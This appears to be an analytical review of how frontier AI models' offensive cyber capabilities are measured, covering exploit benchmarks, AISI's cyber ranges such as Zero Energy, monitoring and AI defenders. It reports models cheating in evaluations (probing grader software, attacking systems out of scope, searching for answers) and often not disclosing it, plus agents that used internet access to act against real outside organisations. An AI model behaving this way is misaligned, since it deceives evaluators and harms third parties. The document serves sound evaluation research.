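According to SecurityWeek, Mythos Preview excelled when it had both an application's code and a live site, but did less well with the code alone. The article connects this to software security expert Gary McGraw's argument, made 20 years ago, that nobody can find design flaws just by staring at code. A running copy also lets a model check whether a suspected flaw is real.

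Someone attacking an open-source application can usually install it and experiment on their own copy. A realistic test for that attacker therefore gives the model both the source code and a running application, and a test that only lets the model read files would understate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report*'s warning about source-code tests applies mainly to closed and custom-built software.

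### Coaching during the run

Testers can also help an agent while it works. Meta did this on its Hack The Box machines by giving the agent the answer to any step it failed. This shows whether a model could do the later steps if someone else did the earlier ones, but it gives little evidence of how far the model would get alone.

Lee and Brumley tried a much lighter form. They repeated all their ExploitBench runs with a scaffold that sent the model up to three types of message, none containing technical advice. If the model went 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, the scaffold sent an instruction to submit what it had. After three-quarters of the turns, the scaffold sent the number remaining and a request to concentrate on the best result still within reach. If the model stopped early, the scaffold sent a request to continue.

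The table covers six of the nine models. It shows for how many of the 41 bugs each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs, first without coaching and then with it.

| Model | Triggers the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Reaches memory outside the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
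| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.5 gained the most from coaching. Its rise from 13 to 22 bugs is probably too large to be luck, and it also reached 20 using OpenAI's own command-line tool without coaching, so the model could do more than its original score of 13 suggested. Some of the gain may be bugs it would otherwise have found but not submitted, because an agent gets credit only for what it submits and one of the coaching messages told it to submit. Some may also come from extra work, since the average cost of a GPT-5.5 run rose from $51 to $67 with coaching. Costs also rose for every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

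Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 16 to 8 is only weak evidence that coaching can do harm. The coached runs had about three times as many failures in the connection to Google's service, and those failures ended runs early. The number of bugs on which Gemini could run the patched code also fell, from 40 to 29. That stage mostly requires reading the patch, and a reminder to submit work seems unlikely to make it so much harder. The average cost of a run fell from $28 to $20, as expected if many runs stopped too soon.

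The drop in Mythos Preview's full exploits, from 18 to 16, could be chance, because the model's results varied from run to run. A model that exploits a given bug a third of the time will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so a second set of uncoached runs could easily have produced two fewer full exploits. But coaching raised the number of bugs on which Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox from 21 to 27.

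Even excluding Gemini's result, coaching clearly helps some models more than others. The same messages nearly doubled GPT-5.5's count at one stage but barely changed the two Claude models' counts at that stage. An evaluator therefore can't correct an uncoached score by adding a fixed amount. Coaching can also widen the gap between models. Opus 4.7 was one bug behind GPT-5.5 in control inside the sandbox without coaching and ten behind with it.

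Early stopping also affected ExploitGym, where the models received no coaching. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable. A human attacker supervising the model could tell it to keep trying. Judging by the ExploitBench results, though, this might not have helped Opus 4.7 much.

### Solutions the designers did not intend

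An agent that gives up on the assigned flaw may look for another. ExploitGym's success counts exclude the many flags that agents captured this way.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
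| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues read some of these runs and found two patterns. In the more common one, the agent came across a stronger flaw near the assigned one while studying the code, and switched to it. In the rarer one, it decided the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the rest of the program for another.

These flags make controlled comparisons harder. Once the agent can use any flaw, a task's difficulty depends on the weakest point in the whole program, which the testers did not choose and may not know about. The programs are old versions, so the model may remember a flaw published years ago. The effect of the supplied information also becomes unclear, since the description and the triggering input concern a flaw that the agent did not use. Counting only flags obtained through the assigned flaw also helps defenders judge how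 urgently they need to fix a particular bug.

A real attacker has no reason to care which flaw worked, so the flag count is in some ways the better guide to what a model could do to these programs. The gap between the top two models is also smaller by flag count. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on the official score, which counts only the assigned flaw (157 against 120), but by 8% when any flaw counts (226 against 210).

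However, the flag count also has problems as a forecast. A flaw the agent remembers is useful only against a machine that hasn't been updated. The testers may also have helped the agent find the new flaws, since they had pointed it to a fragile part of the code. An attacker starting with nothing would have had to find that part first.

ExploitGym uses AI judges to separate the two counts. Wang and colleagues tested two judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, against human experts. The experts, two co-authors of the paper, examined 59 runs that had captured a flag and set aside one that neither could classify. Of the other 58 exploits, 30 used the assigned flaw and 28 did not. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts on all 58. The Claude judge matched them on 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated flaw.

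In the main runs, both judges scored each captured flag, except in the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 experiments, which Anthropic ran using only the Claude judge. The two judges agreed on 294 of 313 flags, and people settled the disagreements. If the Claude judge wrongly accepts 2 in every 28 exploits of an unrelated flaw, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the true number could be several times larger, but it is unlikely to erase the model's lead of 37.

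### Prohibited shortcuts

An agent that uses a different flaw in the same program is still attacking the target, but agents also try to get the answer by going outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that reaches the goal by a route the task should not permit. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer.

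AISI used an AI monitor to read the records of its cyber tests and flag any attempt to cheat. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, although nobody prompted them to. The Decoder reports the rates in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
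| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating, which AISI thinks depends heavily on how each developer trains its models. It treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. However, the figures include failed attempts, which do not raise scores. AISI also reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results, so its published scores are probably not much inflated. This conclusion depends on people and monitors noticing the cheating, because models did not reliably report it when asked and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

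Other evaluators have had more trouble. AISI says that the problem significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

Some of these shortcuts would be useful in a real attack and some would not. Probing the test software has no real counterpart, since a company's network contains no grader with the answer, but attacking a system next to the intended target is ordinary behaviour for an intruder. Looking things up online would help a real attacker if it turned up a published exploit for an unpatched server, but not if it turned up the solution to a practice puzzle. An evaluator who disqualifies all three measures the skill in question more cleanly, but ignores some actions that a real victim would have to worry about.

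### Internet access and containment

AISI used to give agents open internet access in its cyber ranges because a capable human attacker would have it too, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In late July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 range runs used the access to act against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most evaluation activity.

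AISI's testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation, where previously it was the default. AISI also wants finer network controls that keep tests as realistic as possible. But a test with restricted access leaves out a resource that almost every real attacker has, so its score may understate what the same model could do with an open connection. Range scores from before and after the change are also no longer directly comparable. If a new model does worse than expected, the reason may be that it could not download a tool or read a manual. To measure the effect, a tester would have to run the same model on the same range with restricted access and with open access.

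ExploitGym restricted internet access from the start. Wang and colleagues let agents install standard software packages and the tools needed to build V8, but blocked nearly everything else, partly for security and partly to stop agents from finding answers through web searches. The second reason would remain even if containment were perfect, because benchmarks of this kind rely on flaws that are already public. With open access, an agent might find somebody else's exploit, and the test would no longer measure whether it could write one. A real attacker could use that exploit on a server that still has the flaw, and would not need to write their own.

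## Starting access, privileges and network hardening in cyber ranges

An exploit is useful only to someone who can reach the vulnerable machine. In a company network, reaching it can take many steps, because valuable systems sit behind other systems and most accounts don't have permission to use them. Cyber ranges test those steps, which the exploitation benchmarks leave out. An agent's score on a range depends on where in the network it starts, what privileges it has there, and how well the designers have hardened the network by removing weaknesses and limiting what each account and machine can reach.

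### How testers build and score a range

In a cyber range, testers connect virtual machines like a company's computers. Many companies run Windows and manage their accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's software for controlling who can log in to which machine. The machines and accounts under one set of administrators form a domain. Servers called domain controllers hold the domain's password records, so an intruder with administrator rights over the domain controls almost everything in it. Intruders rarely start with those rights. More often they take over one ordinary machine or account, look for a way to a more privileged one, and repeat.

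Testers give the agent a starting point and a goal, such as control of the domain. They can record only whether the agent reaches the goal, or they can divide the attack into steps and count how many it completes. AISI took the second approach with The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where the attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete all 32. AISI's progress chart, which appears in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, also groups the steps into milestones, the ninth of which is full network takeover.

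An agent may take a different route each time, so AISI gave each of the leading models ten runs. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Three of the ten Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from those three runs. The average of 22 does not describe a typical run, and the steps probably vary widely in difficulty.

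### Planted and unplanned routes

Designers usually plant a route through a range to make sure that someone can solve it. They might give one account a weak password and another more permissions than it needs, so that each weakness leads to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built a weak path into its earlier ranges.

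A planted route helps measurement because the testers know that the range has a solution, so they can learn something about the agent from a failure. They also know the steps, so they can give partial credit and compare models that never finish. The disadvantage is that the designers have made sure the network can be beaten. Real networks also have weaknesses, because administrators make mistakes, but these may not form a path to anything valuable. Range designers are also likely to plant familiar kinds of weakness, which a model may have read about many times in training.

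The alternative is to build the network as securely as is practical and let the agent look for its own way in. An agent that succeeds has found a route the designers missed, but a failure is hard to interpret because there may have been no route to find. The ExploitGym tasks that lack a reference exploit have the same problem. Evaluators also can't count the steps in advance, because nobody knows what they will be.

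### Where the attacker starts

Testers use "initial access" for several different positions. They differ a great deal in how much of the attack remains.

| Starting position | What the attacker still has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the network, with no account | Break into an outward-facing system or obtain somebody's login, then continue from there | Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, as designed |
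| Able to connect to internal systems, but with no account | Gain an account or control of a machine, then raise its privileges | Zero Energy as it actually ran |
| A foothold inside the network | Raise privileges and move between machines | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI's first two ranges |
| An administrator's account | Use it to steal data or cause damage | None of the three |

Starting from a foothold is realistic for some attackers. Criminals can buy access from other criminals, a dishonest employee already has an account, and somebody in a large company will eventually open the wrong attachment. For everyone else, a foothold start skips a stage at which an attack can fail. The chance of success from outside is a product:

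P(reaching the goal from outside) = P(getting in) × P(reaching the goal once in)

A range that starts the attacker with a foothold in the network measures only how often the attacker reaches the goal from there. Suppose a model reaches the goal in 60% of runs from a foothold, but an attacker gains a foothold in only one in 20 attempts. Then 3% of attempts would succeed from start to finish.

Privileges matter in the same way. An agent that starts with an ordinary employee's account can log in to some machines, read shared files and look up other accounts. An agent with only a network connection has to obtain those abilities first. Two tests that both start "inside" the same network could therefore differ by several steps in what the agent has to do.

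### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges gave the agent a foothold in a small network with few defences. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from an American security company, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's early research on multi-step attacks. The Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The agent has to get through ordinary office-type IT before it can reach the equipment.

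No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had finished it. AISI also reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three completions to six could be partly or wholly due to chance. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower completions also suggest improvement, so the newer version is probably better, but ten runs are too few to show by how much. Long chains also magnify small differences in reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard,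 a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three runs in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six in ten. Completed runs might therefore double because of a modest gain in reliability, without any new skill.

Cooling Tower also shows how an early obstacle can hide a model's ability at later stages. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's IT sections and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI pointed out that its failure did not necessarily mean it was weak at attacking such equipment. Its score of zero therefore doesn't measure how well it could attack the equipment in power stations or water treatment plants.

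AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and said it would build harder ones.

### Zero Energy

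AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the first results from the hardest of these new ranges. According to the accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a path through a company network that has no deliberately planted route. The designers worked out in advance who might attack and how (threat modelling), and experts reviewed the security design.

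Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest public description of it outside the technical report. SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory installation, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically control the research one.

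The other protections that Zorz lists each make a different part of an intrusion harder:

- single sign-on, which gives the company one central place to control logins
- a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, which keeps powerful credentials off the machines that people use for email and browsing
- signed or encrypted internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder on the network to read or alter messages
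- automatic endpoint protection

The agent started on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. It could connect to the network but had no login for any of the domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, which it had to prove by recovering the stored, scrambled password of the domain's built-in Administrator account. AISI gave it no other guidance.

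| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times out of twelve only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher than that, though it may still fail sometimes.

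The range took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes. Thesis9 rightly objects to some news coverage that set the five hours against the five months, because this compares breaking into a network with building one. Human experts would need an estimated 20 hours to solve The Last Ones, but AISI has not reported an equivalent figure for Zero Energy.

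GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are easier to interpret than most failures on an unplanned route, because the two Astra models got through, which shows that a solution existed. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded in this long attack on a hardened network and Sol never did, but their results on simpler tests were much closer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates on its short network-attack challenges of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

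The way the Astra models got in also surprised AISI, which describes it as "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. But the earlier ranges are a poor baseline for that claim, because a model that can get through by finding a planted weakness has little reason to do original research. Mythos Preview might have behaved the same way on a harder target. Sol's failure is better evidence that the ability is new, because Sol faced the same network as the Astra models.

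### How Zero Energy differed from a real network

AISI published an unusually long list of differences between the range and a real company's network. Some differences probably helped the agents and others probably hindered them.

| Difference | Probable effect on the agents' success |
|---|---|
| A router error gave early access to internal systems | Raised it, possibly by a lot |
| Nobody responded to alerts | Raised it |
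| One group of Windows protections was off | Raised it |
| Patches dated from before September 2026 | Raised it slightly |
| Narrow goal | Unclear |
| No cloud services | Unclear |
| Small network | Unclear |
| No real users or leftover old systems | Lowered it |
| No internet access | Lowered it |

The router error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI had intended the agents to take over outward-facing machines before they could reach anything protected. Zorz reports that a mistake in the router's configuration let an agent's connections pass as internal ones, so it could reach protected services and the domain controllers from the start, though it still had no account. AISI describes this position as assumed compromise, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. The 23 successful runs are therefore strong evidence about what the Astra models can do once they can reach a company's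 internal systems, but little evidence about whether they could have got that far by themselves.

The error was realistic in a sense, because real administrators misconfigure routers too. A review of a network's design will not catch a mistake that someone makes while building it. But the error made the network the agents attacked weaker than the one the experts had reviewed.

The task was easier without a response team. Endpoint protection could block an action automatically, but nobody was there to investigate and disconnect the agent, which was active for more than 40 hours in GPT-6 Astra's median run.

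AISI also switched off virtualisation-based security, a group of Windows protections that isolate sensitive parts of memory, because it worked badly on machines that were themselves virtual. The group includes Credential Guard, which protects login secrets even from an intruder who has taken over the machine that holds them. Intruders often move through Windows networks by using credentials found on one machine to access the next, so a company that runs Credential Guard would probably have been a harder target. How much harder depends on whether the models' routes relied on the kind of credentials it protects.

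The age of the patches probably mattered less. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the machines were at least two months behind on patches, which is not unusual for a real company. An attacker normally exploits such a delay by reading about the newly patched flaws. The agents had no internet access, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's training data ends before the summer of 2026. Flaws that vendors first disclosed in September or later were still there to find, but that model would have had to rediscover them.

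The goal was narrow, and this could bias the result either way. The goal was to recover one administrator's password record, and a real attacker who did that might still fail to steal the company's research or shut the company down. But many attackers do not need control of a whole domain, and someone who wanted a particular set of research files might have been able to stop much earlier.

The effect of leaving out cloud services is just as hard to judge. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today", since most organisations rely on cloud identity providers, managed services and cloud-based security tools. Cloud logins would have given the agents more places to attack from outside, but cloud security tools would have given them more to get past. The range provides no evidence about how well the models can attack cloud systems. Thesis9 similarly notes that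 a small network has fewer ways in but gives an agent less to search and keep track of. Having less to track could help a lot if the agent has to remember what it has learned over many hours.

The network also had no real users and none of the forgotten servers and other leftovers that companies accumulate, which probably made it harder to attack. The agents could not deceive employees or exploit passwords that employees had reused from other sites or saved in shared documents. The lack of internet access was another handicap, which agents on AISI's earlier ranges had not faced.

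Whether Zero Energy was easier or harder to attack than a real network therefore depends on the real network. A large bank with Credential Guard, current patches and a security team on duty all night is probably a harder target. A medium-sized manufacturer with old servers, hundreds of employees and one overworked administrator may well be an easier one, even though nobody planted any weaknesses there either. The bank has more reason than the manufacturer to doubt that the 12 out of 12 result applies to it.

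### Separate starting points

The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Thesis9 says the purpose is to separate the ability to break in from the ability to move around afterwards. These are the two factors in the product above, and a single score from outside would combine them. If a model solved the range in 2 of 10 runs from outside, the testers could not tell from that score whether it usually failed to get in or usually got in and then failed to reach the research domain. A second set of runs from inside would let them distinguish the two. The inside start would also prevent a repeat of the problem with Cooling Tower, where an obstacle near the beginning kept testers from seeing how well the model could handle the later steps.

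The two results would also be useful to different people. A company deciding how urgently to patch its outward-facing servers needs to know how often a model gets in from outside, while one deciding whether to divide its network into separate forests needs to know how far a model gets once inside. For estimating uplift, the outside start suits an attacker with no access, and the inside start suits one who has bought a stolen login.

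### What the result is a floor for

AISI says readers should take the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and AISI did not try to find the hardest network they could defeat, so the results do not show where the models start to fail. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve performance, but AISI did not measure any of these.

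The claim holds for what the Astra models are able to do, but not for how often they would succeed against real companies. They can do at least this much in this environment without their safeguards. Their success rate here would be a lower bound for real attacks only if the range were at least as hard as the real targets, and it was easier than a well-defended company. Nobody has tested the same models against Zero Energy with the router fixed, Credential Guard on and a response team at work. They might succeed in far fewer than 12 of 12 attempts under those conditions, or they might still succeed every time.

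Perfect scores also make the two best models hard to compare. Both solved every completed run and differed only in speed, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median time a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's. That gap in speed does not show how far apart their success rates would be on a harder range.

### How much the hardening mattered

Hardening alone did not stop the Astra models, which got past a combination of separate forests, restricted administration, protected internal traffic and automatic endpoint protection, with no planted route and no human help. The same measures may not protect a company from an attacker who has a foothold in its network and access to these models without their safeguards. AISI also sees the result as supporting OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating.

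The results do not rule out an effect from hardening. The controls may have slowed the Astra models by many hours, which matters a great deal on a monitored network. They may also be why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. If so, hardening a network would widen the gap between models, as mitigations do in ExploitGym. The Zero Energy results are consistent with that pattern but cannot confirm it, because AISI has not published results for Sol on the same network with the controls off.

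Comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones does not isolate the effect of their different controls, because the ranges also differ in layout, starting access, goal and internet access, and only one has a planted route. The models tested differ too. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but cannot put a precise number on the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts, while Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The models have clearly improved, but it is unknown how much the extra controls reduced the measured improvement.

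The result and Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets" can both be true, although they seem to conflict. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, but few security engineers would call it fully hardened, because a major group of Windows protections is off, the patches are old and there is an open path through the router. "Hardened" has no agreed measure, so defenders who want to know which description fits their own network need the list of controls more than the label.

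Measuring the effect of each control would require repeated runs on the same range with one control changed at a time, as Wang and colleagues' switches allow for software. The Astra models already succeed every time, so removing a control could only change how long they take. Tests of these models would be more informative if they added controls, starting with Credential Guard and a repaired router. GPT-5.6 Sol is better suited to tests that remove controls, because it failed against the full set. If it began to succeed when AISI merged the three forests into one, for instance, that would be direct evidence of how much the separation had protected the range against a model of that strength.

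## Monitoring and response during an attack

Zero Energy, like AISI's earlier ranges, had no response team. In passive ranges like these, an agent that sets off an alert can carry on as before, because nobody disconnects the machines it has taken over or resets the passwords it has stolen. The agent has no reason to avoid detection, and it needs to work quickly only if it might run out of tokens.

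On a cyber range with no active defences, a noisy agent gets the same score as a quiet one. Ghanem said in 2025 that an agent's ability to evade a monitoring system was "probably the first thing that I want to check".

Scores on a passive range also don't reflect the value of speed. Suppose that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out for good. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy (15.4 hours) would have about a 20% chance of finishing before it was shut out, compared with about 1% for one as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run (42.6 hours). Both models have perfect scores on the range, so their scores don't show this difference. The 10% is an invented figure, and the real one would depend on how much noise the agent makes and how good the team is.

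### Blocking, detection and response

Automated blocking stops an action that matches a rule. Endpoint protection can do this, and so can a web application firewall, which rejects website requests that look like attacks. The attacker can usually try another action straight away.

Detection without response means that software flags suspicious activity, but nobody acts on the alert in time. The alert may help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop the attack.

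An active defender changes the network during an attack, for instance by isolating a machine. This can remove access the attacker already had. Blocking and detection alone are passive defences, because the network stays the same whatever the attacker does.

The same monitoring product can provide detection with or without response. If it raises an alert at 3 a.m. and the company's security staff come in at nine, the company has detection without response for six hours.

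### AISI's test of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise against a real system with working monitoring. The target was a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which had no real users or data but had the same detection systems and defences as the live platform.

The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. Their goals were to gain more privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. One model used under £150 of tokens to find a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Nobody had planted the underlying flaw or known about it, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

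A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has sensors on the machines, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

AISI does not list staying unnoticed among the agents' goals. This makes the basic system's failure look worse, since it missed agents that had no particular reason to hide. It also makes the advanced system's partial success less reassuring, because a more careful attacker might have been harder to detect. The lack of real users may also have helped the advanced system, since odd traffic stands out more when there is little other traffic.

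The exercise shows that an agent can find an unplanned route through a professionally run cloud platform, and that a paid alerting system can miss the attack entirely. It covers only one organisation and two monitoring systems, so it does not show how often either would happen elsewhere. It also tested detection but not response. AISI does not report whether the first useful alert came before or after the agent reached the data, or whether its staff would have recognised that alert as an attack. The exercise therefore does not show how often a security team would have stopped the agent.

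### Tasks behind web application firewalls

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against automated blocking. In three of the benchmark's tasks, the agent had to exploit a known vulnerability in a web application behind a firewall. Each task had a different, widely used open-source firewall in its latest stable version, with no publicly known weaknesses. Seven models had up to five attempts at each task, with up to 150 steps per attempt, and none solved any of the three.

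Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not get past standard defences. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models also failed most of the tasks without firewalls. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 7 of 17 tasks on a single undefended machine. A model with that success rate would fail three tasks in a row about one time in five, even if the firewalls had no effect. All seven models scored zero on the three tasks with firewalls, which is stronger evidence, but models often fail the same tasks, so these are not seven independent tests. Separating the effect of the firewalls from the difficulty of the tasks would require running the models on the same three applications with the firewalls off.

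The result is also out of date. Liu and colleagues published it in October 2025, and the models tested included GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was its developer's strongest model. It is good evidence that those models were poor at attacking defended websites, but it does not show what the Astra models could do.

Another possible defence is a decoy, a fake system that exists to attract intruders, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Liu and colleagues list decoys among the defences that a realistic test should include, but their three defended tasks use only firewalls. Their nearest equivalent is a set of tasks that mix vulnerable machines with fully patched ones. Several models could exploit one flaw when its machine stood alone, but none could when the same machine was part of a larger group. The extra machines distracted the agents but did not raise alarms, so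 this result shows only one way a decoy might help.

### Matches between AI attackers and AI defenders

A web application firewall checks every request against its rules, but a defender can also repair the underlying flaw. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on the Hack The Box platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent defending its own machine with full administrator access and another attacking the other team's machine, knowing only its network address. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

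| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent gained initial access | 13 (28%) |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| It patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 (24%) |
| It did both, and nobody broke in | 7 (15%) |

The defenders patched flaws about twice as often as the attackers got in. But when Balassone and colleagues counted only patches that left all services fully available, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They present this as evidence against the claim that AI gives attackers an inherent advantage.

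The comparison does not support much of a conclusion either way, because patching one flaw and breaking into a machine are different tasks, and equal success rates need not mean that the two sides are evenly matched. The strictest measure also counts the defence as successful when the attacker found nothing, which must have happened often, since the most common result was a draw in which neither side captured a flag. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar 20-minute matches between other models, with ties on 40 to 50% of machines and little offensive success. Neither set of matches included an attacker facing an undefended machine, so they do not show how much the defenders reduced the attackers' success.

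In the matches, more than half of the defenders that patched a flaw failed the availability test, which shows why it matters whether services stay up. If a test measured only whether the attacker got in, a defender could score well by switching off the company's website.

### Ranges with AI defenders

In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026) tested the same attacker, an agent team using Claude Opus 4.6, in two large simulated networks, first with no defender and then with an AI defender. One network belonged to a fictional technology company, and the other joined a healthcare provider to a government agency. The defenders used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own machines. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the experiments and has an interest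 in showing that AI defenders work.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Duration | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min | – |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min | About 20 minutes |
| Two organisations | None | All 15 | About 48 h over several sessions | – |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
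| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min | Never |

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender made the attack take about three times as long but did not prevent the attacker from taking over the domain. It had reset every password in the domain but left the factory passwords on its own monitoring systems, and the attacker got in through those. The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker much sooner, but it reset no passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. Without a competent response, its early detection did not help, and the result was about the same as having no defender.

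On the two-organisation network, the defenders' effect looks smaller when sessions of more similar length are compared. The attacker took over all 15 machines without defenders and none with them, but the undefended attack took about 48 hours in total, while the defended sessions lasted less than seven. Undefended sessions of between 4 and 12 hours are a fairer comparison, and they ended with the attacker in control of only three to eight machines.

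In the alias2-mini session, the defender watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack, yet the attacker still took over nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this to protections that were already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The same protections may partly explain the Opus 4.6 defender's result, although that defender did detect the attacker and shut it out 16 minutes later. Each defended condition had only one session, so luck could explain much of the variation.

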